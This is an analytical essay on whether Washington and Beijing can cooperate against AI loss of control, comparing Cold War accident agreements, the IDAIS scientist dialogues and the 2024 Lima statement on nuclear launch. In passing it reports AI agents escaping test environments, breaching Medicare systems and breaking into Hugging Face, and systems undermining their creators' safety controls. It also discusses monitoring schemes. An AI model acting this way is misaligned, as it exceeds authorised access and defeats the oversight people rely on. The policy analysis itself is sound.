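In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip triggered false warnings that first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles were on their way, and American bomber crews started their engines. Probably that same month, Carter's national security advisor, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call in the middle of the night about 2,200 Soviet missiles. He learned that it was a mistake a minute before he meant to call the president. He had not woken his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball places it on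 3 June 1980. The Soviet Union had a false alarm in September 1983, when its satellites reported American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was wrong.

Brown found the November alarm largely reassuring because people had overruled a computer's mistake. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that the same error could have ended much worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. NORAD's own staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but were told there was no money for it. American and Soviet generals could each see, without trusting the other side's intentions, that a cheap component might start a war neither side wanted, which made the danger believable in both capitals. But the quarrel over Brezhnev's message shows that officials can recognise a shared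 danger and still treat a rival's complaint about it as a move in the rivalry.

### What Pugwash contributed

Scientists from both blocs were discussing nuclear dangers before the hotline existed. Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for such meetings in 1955, and two years later about thirty scientists gathered in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village that gave its name to a long series of conferences. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a similar effort, though he has an interest in the comparison because he co-founded the institute that hosted one of the dialogues. Pugwash's 1995 Nobel Peace Prize shows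 that people admired its work, but it is weak evidence that the treaties depended on it.

Historians generally give Pugwash a more modest role, as one of several routes by which ideas reached governments. The ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles, is probably the best case for Pugwash's influence. In the 1960s American scientists told their Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash and elsewhere, that such defences would only push the other side to build more missiles. Kosygin rejected this reasoning when he met Johnson in 1967, yet his government signed the treaty five years later. The scientists may well have made the idea familiar in Moscow. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to bargain, since missile defences were expensive and unreliable and the United States had started building its own.

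The case for Pugwash's influence is weaker for the agreements on accidents. Miller attributes the hotline to the shock of the Cuban crisis, and the U.S. Department of State traces the 1971 agreement to working groups within the official SALT talks. If Pugwash is the model, scientists who discuss loss of control can reasonably hope to prepare an idea that governments will adopt once they have some other reason to want it.

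### How far the comparison holds

The United States and the Soviet Union each owned weapons that could go off by accident, so each could order better safeguards for its own forces, and neither could dismiss accidents as the other's problem. The same is partly true of AI, since American and Chinese models have both escaped test environments. But companies own these models, and a government may learn about an accident late, as the Medicare breach showed.

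AI differs most from the Cold War precedent in that the Cold War rivals had also lived through a crisis together, while no AI incident has yet brought the United States and China close to war. A direct line had been proposed for years without success, but Moscow accepted it within six months of the Cuban crisis. Advocates are in effect asking both governments to do before a crisis what Washington and Moscow managed only after one. That isn't impossible, since the 1971 agreement followed no particular accident, although the officials who negotiated it remembered Cuba.

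By 1976, thirteen years after signing the hotline agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed on a numbered list of the kinds of event that counted as accidents. No comparable list exists for loss of control of AI, and researchers don't share a definition of the term. A list for AI would be harder to write, because a nuclear detonation is a physical event, while whether an AI agent has broken out of its limits depends on what its operators authorised, and often only they know that. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026 will face this problem.

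Sceptics also often point out, correctly, that satellites could count missiles but nothing similar can count AI models or measure how dangerous they are. This is a serious obstacle to any limit on AI, but it matters less for warnings, because none of the agreements on accidents depended on counting anything. At sea, both crews could see a violation. A false alarm inside a command centre was as invisible to the other side as an accident in an AI laboratory would be, and the Soviet Union probably learned of the 1979 false alarm from American newspapers.

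The two dangers also work differently. The superpowers mainly feared a mistaken response to an accident or a false alarm, which an explanation can prevent if it arrives in time and the other side believes it. An explanation can also prevent a mistaken response to an AI accident that a rival takes for an attack. But if nobody can stop an AI system, explaining it to Beijing would not switch it off. Brown was reassured in 1979 because people could overrule the machine, which is no longer possible in a severe loss of control.

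The comparison therefore supports an agreement between rivals to warn each other and explain accidents much better than it supports the claim that they will cooperate to keep AI itself under control.

### An arms race that continued

None of these agreements slowed the arms race. By outside estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to 40,000 in 1986. When the governments signed the hotline agreement, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step" and hoped that broader measures would follow. Some did, but the large cuts to both arsenals came only as the Cold War was ending.

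Advocates find this encouraging because the rivals cooperated on accidents without first trusting each other or ending their competition. They argue that the United States and China therefore need not settle their differences over Taiwan or computer chips first. Sceptics reply that the superpowers agreed on measures that required them to give up almost nothing, such as a teleprinter link that left both sides' missiles in place.

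Both readings fit the record, but the sceptics' objection is more serious for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The superpowers could build more missiles while making each one harder to launch by mistake. If AI developers rush to release more capable systems before they know how to control them, the race itself is a source of accidents. A hotline might help the two governments survive some accidents, but the race would make others more likely.

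### Crisis lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China set up a direct line of this kind between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008, but Washington has had trouble getting Beijing to answer. A 1998 agreement also provides for regular talks on safety at sea.

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said that it had used faulty maps, an explanation that many people in China did not believe. President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, and Chinese officials left the American embassy's calls unanswered for hours. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House official responsible for Asia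 policy, complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue.

Of these cases, the Belgrade bombing most closely resembles a loss of control of AI. The United States said it had made a terrible mistake, China suspected that the bombing was deliberate, and their leaders did not speak during the days when an explanation would have mattered most.

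Moscow did not always use its line either. Miller notes that nobody used it in the tense weeks before the 1967 war. Kosygin sent the first message once the fighting started. Beijing has more often withheld contact when it is angry. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks, including those on safety at sea. Chinese officials have also argued that the real danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China, and that rules for safe encounters would make it easier for them to stay. By this reasoning, a crisis line protects the side that takes the risks, and Beijing could argue that an AI incident channel would protect American AI companies in the same way.

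Some Americans also have doubts. Pedrozo (2012), a law article, partly credits the 1972 agreement with improving relations between the American and Soviet navies but opposes a similar agreement with China. One objection, in UNCLOS Debate's *Five reasons why INCSEA agreements with China would be a bad idea*, is that the agreement would not cover the coastguard ships and fishing boats that China often uses to confront other countries. Another, in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, is that it would raise the Chinese navy's standing by treating it as an equal of the American one. Miller also cites a warning by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution that hotlines can carry propaganda and deception.

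Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks, and in September 2024 the American commander in the Pacific spoke by video with his Chinese counterpart for the first time. But these contacts came as relations improved. An AI accident could happen when relations are at their worst, and a Chinese officer might then need permission from the political leadership before answering the phone.

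## Scientists' dialogues and unofficial talks

There has been no AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, so people who want the US and Chinese governments to take loss of control seriously have mostly tried to persuade scientists and policy experts in both countries. They hope that those experts will persuade their governments. This method is slower, but if it works, premise 3 could come true without a disaster.

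### How experts might persuade a government

Five things have to happen:

1. Experts from both countries meet and agree that loss of control is a real danger.
2. They agree on something that governments could do about it.
3. Some of them take these conclusions to officials at home.
4. The officials come to believe that the danger is real and that it threatens their own country.
5. Because they believe this, they change a policy or agree to negotiate.

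Experts publish statements, governments often publish summaries of meetings, and most new policies eventually become public. It is much harder to observe whether an official has changed their mind, and why. An official who starts to worry about runaway AI may have heard about it from a scientist or read about an incident in the news. Officials can also talk about the danger without believing in it, to make a rival look reckless.

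*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that Track II statements on AI "informed" later official negotiations. That could mean that the statements changed what the negotiators wanted, or only that somebody in a delegation had read them. In a study of a Chinese AI safety organisation, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research organisation in Washington, argued more cautiously that thinking about AI safety can spread naturally between different political systems but takes different forms in each. If so, a Chinese official could adopt the phrase "AI safety" but mean something different from the scientists who promoted it.

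### From Oxford to Venice

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have met five times and published a statement each time. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS.

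The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Nineteen people, only four of them from Chinese institutions, signed a statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, then described "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether".

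The signatories asked governments to register the most capable models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also wanted governments to define red lines. Operators would have to shut down any AI system that crossed one at once, along with every copy. Developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments would fund safety research in the same proportion.

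In March 2024 the group met in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names misuse and loss of control as possible causes of a catastrophe. It also makes the Cold War comparison itself, stating that scientists and governments once worked together to help avert a thermonuclear war and need to coordinate again. About half of the roughly two dozen signatories came from Chinese institutions or companies. They included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu AI; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, also signed.

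The Beijing signatories specified five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

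The rules on copying, power and deception address loss of control. The rule on weapons addresses misuse, and the rule on cyberattacks could address either. The signatories asked states to write matching rules into domestic law and to let countries into global markets only if an international audit found that their rules were good enough.

A list like this is more useful to officials than a general warning because it describes behaviour that a regulator could look for. But two governments could still disagree for years about when an AI system had gained power "unduly". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to crossing the line on cyberattacks, and may have crossed it, depending on how much the break-in cost.

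The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, brought in more people with political experience. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Cuéllar's signature is a reason to treat Carnegie as an interested party on how safety ideas spread.

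This time the signatories concentrated on institutions. They wanted each state to create an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities to draw up a global contingency plan together. Before deploying a sufficiently capable model, developers would have to make a safety case, an analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. States would also fund research on how to check each other's claims about safety. Gardels printed a version of the statement in which funding for this research would eventually reach a third of all AI research and development. In the version IDAIS published, the signatories ask only for "a significant fraction".

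The Venice signatories also asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities. This comes close to premise 4, but it is a request, and the signatories gave states little reason to think a rival would respect the separation.

### Shanghai and London compared

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was most clearly about loss of control. The scientists discussed AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control. According to the newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, an organisation that promotes AI safety in China, the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI, also signed, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun.

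Concordia AI noted that the earlier statements had placed most of the risk in the future. In Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They wanted developers to test and monitor advanced models, and wanted states to agree on red lines that an international body would help verify. They also called for research on systems designed to be safe from the start.

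Nine months later, the scientists put a different danger first, the misuse of AI by attackers. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell among the signatories. In the full text, given in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories ask states to recognise "the common threat" from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They had in mind attacks by criminals, terrorist groups and lone individuals, and predicted that within a year such people, even with very few resources, would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state.

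Loss of control appears only in the final paragraph, as one of the future risks of which the cyberattacks should serve as a warning. In London the scientists feared that people might misuse AI systems that followed orders, whereas their concern in Shanghai was that a system might act against its makers' wishes.

The London requests are also more practical. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They asked leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Governments and developers would agree on thresholds above which a model must be tested before release and its release might be delayed. A legal compact would make this agreement binding. Countries would share signs of AI-enabled attacks, and laboratories that make synthetic DNA would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

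### Which danger travels best

The simplest explanation for the change is that cyberattacks had become an urgent problem. In London the scientists wrote that AI systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's limited release of its model Claude Mythos that same spring had raised security concerns and led the Trump administration to consider reviewing new models before release. The scientists meet about once a year, so they could reasonably write about a problem they expected to cause damage before their next meeting.

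But misuse is probably also easier to discuss than loss of control. Both governments already have police and intelligence services that pursue criminals and terrorists, so they can discuss misuse without accepting a new theory about how machines will behave. They also don't have to admit that their own leading companies might be unable to control their products, as they eventually would when discussing loss of control.

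Other unofficial talks have had similar results, with the two sides agreeing about dangers from outsiders. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a Track II dialogue on AI in national security. MacCarthy and Schonander credit it with helping to prepare for the Geneva talks of May 2024, but give no details that could be checked. As evidence of more recent progress, they cite a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have issued a joint statement on protecting modern biology from "malicious exploitation".

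The contrast was clearest in Shanghai in July 2025, when scientists at the IDAIS meeting wrote about AI systems deceiving their makers, while Chinese companies' safety commitments emphasized people abusing AI systems. The meeting ended on 25 July, and the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, opened in the same city the next day. There, companies and institutes published a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI developers. Concordia AI found that the revision committed signatories to doing more to assess the abuse of AI systems in high-risk situations. The revision also dropped the earlier version's reference to AI agents, the kind of system most likely to act without instructions. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the state-affiliated institute that promotes the commitments, warned at the conference that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear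 weapons.

Chinese experts were still interested in loss of control after the London meeting. On 30 April 2026, eleven days after it ended, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, spoke at a public event on Capitol Hill in Washington with two Western researchers, Max Tegmark and David Krueger. According to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), all four argued that advanced AI could plausibly become uncontrollable. The London meeting also took place before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the scientists might have given loss of control more space if they had met in August.

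The two countries seem to find it easier to agree on misuse than on loss of control. This only partly helps the shared-threat argument, which is about loss of control, though some of the London proposals would help with both dangers. A government that tests a model's ability to attack computer networks learns something about what the model might do on its own and what a criminal might do with it. Checking customers' identities and screening DNA orders mainly protect against misuse.

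MacCarthy and Schonander also report an argument by S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects like those of the Covid pandemic. Washington therefore has its own reason to want Chinese factories protected. Harm from misuse is easier to explain as a shared threat than loss of control is, because an official can follow this reasoning without believing anything about future AI. The same reasoning would apply to an attack that an AI agent carried out without instructions, though advocates rarely describe loss of control in such economic terms.

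### An American visit to Shanghai and Beijing

Three Americans made the harder case in person days after the London meeting. Steven Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, is a retired FBI agent who has twice served on the staff of the National Security Council. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, used to direct AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Karson Elmgren studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and has worked at OpenAI. They arrived in Shanghai on 22 April 2026 and left Beijing six days later. They spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry.

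*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that the three approached loss of control differently. Beall drew on Western and Confucian thought to argue for restraint. Elmgren talked about supervising systems that are too complex for people to check unaided. His methods included several layers of monitoring, using AI to oversee other AI, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Kelly presented a method that his institute had adapted from intelligence work, in which analysts decide in advance which signs would precede a loss of control and then watch for them.

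Kelly's approach is probably the easiest for a security official to accept. Intelligence services routinely watch for attacks they consider unlikely, so an official could adopt it without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The approach also turns a vague worry into a task that a particular office can do.

The three told their hosts that AI presents risks "neither country can manage alone". But each government could adopt Kelly's warning signs and Elmgren's monitoring by itself, and would benefit even if the other did nothing. To show that neither can manage the risks alone, the three would also have to establish premise 2, and their published account says little about it.

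Kelly and colleagues reported even less about the replies. They wrote that they had "listened carefully" to how their counterparts approached the same problems, but they described no Chinese participant's opinion of loss of control and no disagreement. This may be discretion, but readers have to take the main conclusion on trust. The three concluded that there was a basis for "structured dialogue" that would serve both countries, and that cooperation on these risks was "not a concession". They published this on 13 May, just before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, when they had good reason to be encouraging.

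The visit shows that Chinese hosts were willing to give Americans a platform to talk about loss of control, and that some officials were willing to meet them, but not that anyone changed their mind. After the Washington summit in September, Kelly and two colleagues from his institute returned to the subject in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Regular talks are a more modest aim than a shared view of the danger, and probably easier to achieve.

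### What the signatures are worth

Most people who attend a dialogue on AI safety were probably worried about the subject already, since they chose to spend several days on it. Eleven of the nineteen people who signed at Oxford signed again in Beijing, and the four founders have been the core of the group throughout. Agreement between Russell and Yao is therefore weak evidence that sceptics find the argument persuasive, though it shows that concern about loss of control exists in more than one country. The signatures of company leaders in Beijing are somewhat stronger evidence, because those people had something to lose from strict rules, but nothing obliged them to follow the red lines.

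*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an article on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, quotes Zhang Ya-Qin as saying that IDAIS had "played a pivotal role in understanding the key issues". He is well placed to know what he and his colleagues learned, but his remark about the participants does not directly support premise 3, which is about governments.

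A second doubt is whether Chinese participants can speak freely. Many work for state universities and institutes, and Fu Ying spent her career in the foreign ministry, so they have reason to avoid embarrassing their government in front of foreigners. Americans sometimes give them another reason to be careful. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials defend official talks on AI safety partly because Washington can learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese scientist who reads this may well say less at the next meeting, including an unofficial one.

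Participants may also carry official messages. Yao has warned that people may find it hard to control AI once it is more intelligent than they are. In remarks covered in Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he also praised Shanghai as a potential world centre for AI safety governance. This praise suits China's government, which has proposed a global AI cooperation organisation headquartered there. Yao may still be sincere, since a person can believe in a danger and also want their own country to lead the response.

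The Americans face the same suspicion. Kelly and colleagues stressed that they did not represent their government, but wrote that they had "made the American case" and that American voices should not be absent "when the frameworks are being built". A Chinese official could easily read this as a bid for influence over the rules. Two of the three had worked on national security in Washington, so the official might also assume that the government had sent them.

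Every choice of participants involves a trade-off between credibility with the other side and access to government. Independent scientists are more believable but may know nobody in government. Former officials can get a message to a minister, but their hosts will wonder whether the government they once served wrote it. A mixed group like the one in Beijing is a sensible compromise, although it makes it harder to tell where a particular view comes from.

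One way to judge a speaker's sincerity is to look for statements that are inconvenient for their own government. On Capitol Hill, Xue Lan praised China's approach to regulation, which carried no political risk for him. He also proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers would work together on safety technology and monitor risks. This proposal fits Beijing's general support for cooperation, so it is weak evidence of what he privately thinks of the danger.

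### Access to leaders

Zheng Nanning is a senior AI scientist and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. In April 2025 he briefed the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. According to Concordia AI, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai three months later that once AI is in charge of its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that countries and companies might gain a temporary strategic advantage by deploying AI quickly, but that doing so would probably weaken human oversight.

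Zheng's case shows that an expert who worries about loss of control can reach the most powerful people in China, but it fits the IDAIS model less well. His public warning came after the briefing, and Concordia AI doesn't report that he raised the subject with the Politburo. He had not spoken publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI before, and safety took up one slide of his speech in Shanghai. He did not sign the Oxford, Beijing or Venice statements, and he may have reached his view without help from the dialogues.

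After the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. The organisers wrote that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", although this may have been politeness rather than agreement. In July 2025 Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Hinton then met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. According to the official summaries, Hinton called for AI to remain under human control, but the summaries do not specify which risks he and the officials discussed. Concordia AI thinks it likely that he raised loss of control, since he talked about it so much in public that week. This is a reasonable guess, although Concordia AI's chief executive had signed the Shanghai statement.

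In the same week, Premier Li Qiang said that people should always control AI. China's ruling party wants control over most technologies, so he might have said this even without the scientists' influence.

Participants in unofficial dialogues seem to have less access to senior officials in the United States than in China. The organisers of IDAIS describe no meeting with senior US officials comparable to those in Beijing and Shanghai. Senator Bernie Sanders, who chaired the Capitol Hill event, can draw attention to an issue but doesn't negotiate with China. Kelly and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent that described a standing effort within the Trump administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. That suggests some officials were already watching for loss of control, but it doesn't connect their concern to any unofficial dialogue. The argument that loss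 of control is a shared threat has to persuade both governments, so organisers who put all their effort into convincing Beijing could succeed and still find no partner in Washington.

Neither the organisers of IDAIS nor Kelly and colleagues report comparing officials who heard the argument with similar officials who did not. In principle, researchers could do this by recruiting officials who work on policy toward China or the United States and randomly assigning them to three groups. One would hear that loss of control threatens both countries, another would hear that misuse does, and the third would get a neutral briefing on AI. Some weeks later, the researchers would ask everyone which joint measures they supported and how much competitive advantage they would give up for them.

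The last question matters most, because an official may agree in private that runaway AI would be terrible for everyone and still approve the next step in the race. Even a good experiment would measure only what officials say they would do, and serving officials in Beijing would probably be hard to recruit. It would still be better evidence than a list of signatures, because it could show whether the argument changes anyone's answer.

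## Human control of nuclear launch and military decisions

The American and Chinese governments held their own talks while the scientists were drafting red lines. The clearest result under Biden is a single sentence from November 2024, which both governments published, on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Advocates of the shared-threat argument can cite it in support of premise 4, since two rivals accepted a limit on AI while still competing over the technology. How much it supports the premise depends on what the two governments were agreeing to.

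### From Woodside to Geneva

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The American summary, archived by The American Presidency Project, gives their purpose as addressing "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improving AI safety. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced the talks without giving a purpose. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and found the official Chinese statement vaguer than the American one. But the Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting a channel for AI emergencies.

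The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Neither side expected a tangible outcome, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry. Earlier that month, however, a State Department official had urged China to match the United States' 2022 promise to preserve human control over nuclear weapons.

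The four participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in 2026 recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI and preferred to discuss export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and other technology to China. The Chinese foreign ministry had published its own account on WeChat at the time, which Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated. The ministry wrote that China wanted the United Nations to lead on governing AI, and that its delegation had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions. The English version in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) was harsher and called the American measures "restrictions and repression". The ministry also wrote that both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities.

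The two accounts agree that China complained about export controls. They are also compatible on runaway AI, since a delegation can acknowledge "risks" in general and still dismiss that one. But the American statement issued at the time, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), didn't mention runaway AI either. The specific danger it cited was misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The claim that the Chinese side dismissed loss of control therefore rests on later recollections. It is plausible, since four people gave the newspaper much the same story, but some of them may have wanted to explain why the talks achieved so little.

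The American delegation had also made its own task harder by asking Chinese officials to recognise a common danger at the same meeting where it accused their government of causing a different one. The next day the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published an opinion article titled *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024).

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That is the full commitment, and it doesn't mention AI. The connection to AI comes from the sentences before and after it, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

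*Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (Pekingnology, 2024) prints China's summary of the meeting beside the American one. The Chinese sentence on nuclear weapons is almost the same, except that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control instead of affirming it. But the Chinese summary has no sentence on military AI. It also leaves out the need to address AI risks and improve AI safety, keeping only the hope for international cooperation and AI "for good and for all". Human control of nuclear launch is therefore the only safeguard against AI that the leaders endorse in the Chinese version.

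The length of the negotiation is unclear. When a reporter asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." That suggests a year at most, although the two sides could have raised the subject before Woodside without agreeing. The American request of early May 2024 suggests that Beijing took at least six months to accept. Another reporter at the same briefing said that China had in the meantime refused to sign a text, drawn from a meeting in Seoul, that ruled out the use of AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for China's decision-making.

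Sullivan said more about the American reasons in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not believe that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a long-term risk that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control was a straightforward proposition to start with. He described the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, and distinguished it from arms control, which limits how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. The Cold War accords on accidents were also risk reduction measures.

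### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but some descriptions make it sound broader. The Los Angeles Times wrote that both sides had agreed to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons". Command and control normally also includes the computers that interpret warnings of an attack and the links that carry orders to the forces.

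Early warning is probably the most serious gap. In the false alarm of November 1979, a display showed a Soviet attack, but NORAD officers rejected it because their radars and satellites had detected nothing. If an AI system had combined all the sensor data before anyone saw it and had reported the same attack with high confidence, the officers might have had nothing to check the report against. A president who then ordered retaliation would still have complied with the Lima sentence, because a human made the decision.

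The sentence also permits AI systems that advise the person who decides. Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, warned in a November 2026 interview with VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. He was speaking about military decisions in general, but a leader who believes missiles are incoming has less time to decide than almost any other commander. Neither government defined "human control" in its Lima summary, so a leader who approved a machine's recommendation in ten seconds, without understanding it, would arguably satisfy both texts.

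Neither summary provides for verification. Checking would be hard, since states guard their launch procedures closely and a system might have an automatic mode that its operators leave off in peacetime. The lack of verification matters less than it would in a treaty on warhead numbers, because each government has its own reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war.

### Delegating a launch and losing control of a machine

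The Lima sentence also doesn't directly address AI that escapes control. It deals with delegating launch decisions, which means deliberately letting a system fire without a person's approval. A government can avoid that danger by choosing not to delegate. Nobody chooses to lose control of an AI system, so a government can promise only to take precautions, which might fail.

Delegation and loss of control can each happen without the other. A government might order a machine to retaliate automatically if it detects nuclear explosions on the country's territory. If the machine did so after a real attack, it would have done exactly what the government wanted, so the government would have delegated the decision without losing control. If an AI agent got into the missile-warning network of a government that had never delegated anything to AI, that would be a loss of control without delegation.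 The Medicare breach followed the same pattern on a very small scale, since Australia had given OpenAI's agent no role in its systems.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the opportunity to do damage as one condition for a severe loss of control, and authority to launch nuclear missiles would be about the worst opportunity a government could give an AI system. If both governments keep their word, a malfunctioning system could not launch the missiles by itself, but it could still give false information to the person who can. The Lima rule therefore reduces the harm a runaway system might do only as long as that person can tell when the system is wrong.

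Agreeing not to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI was much easier than agreeing about loss of control. A leader who controls nuclear weapons has no obvious wish to give that power away, to a machine or to anyone else. Biden and Xi did not need to agree on how future AI will behave, because even a general who has never heard of misalignment knows that computers make mistakes. Premise 2 is also easy to accept here. If a Chinese system fired missiles at the United States by mistake, it would kill Americans who had no part in the accident, and American retaliation could then kill people in China.

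Each president also made a promise about forces under his command. If Biden had promised that no American AI system would escape control, he would have had to take responsibility for OpenAI and its competitors, and perhaps slow them down.

### A precedent or a promise that cost nothing

Sullivan considers Lima a precedent. He told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that it was "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI". The circumstances partly support him. At the same meeting Xi criticised American export controls, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and Biden defended them. That dispute had dominated much of the Geneva meeting six months earlier and was still unresolved when the two governments agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. Lima is therefore a small example of rivals cooperating on AI risk while they compete.

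The sceptical view is that the Lima sentence required no work from either government, whereas even the Cold War hotline required some from both. If nobody was about to let AI launch nuclear weapons, as Sullivan believed, each president promised not to do something he had no plan to do. Any government can make such a promise, whether or not it fears AI, so the promise is weak evidence of what either government believes.

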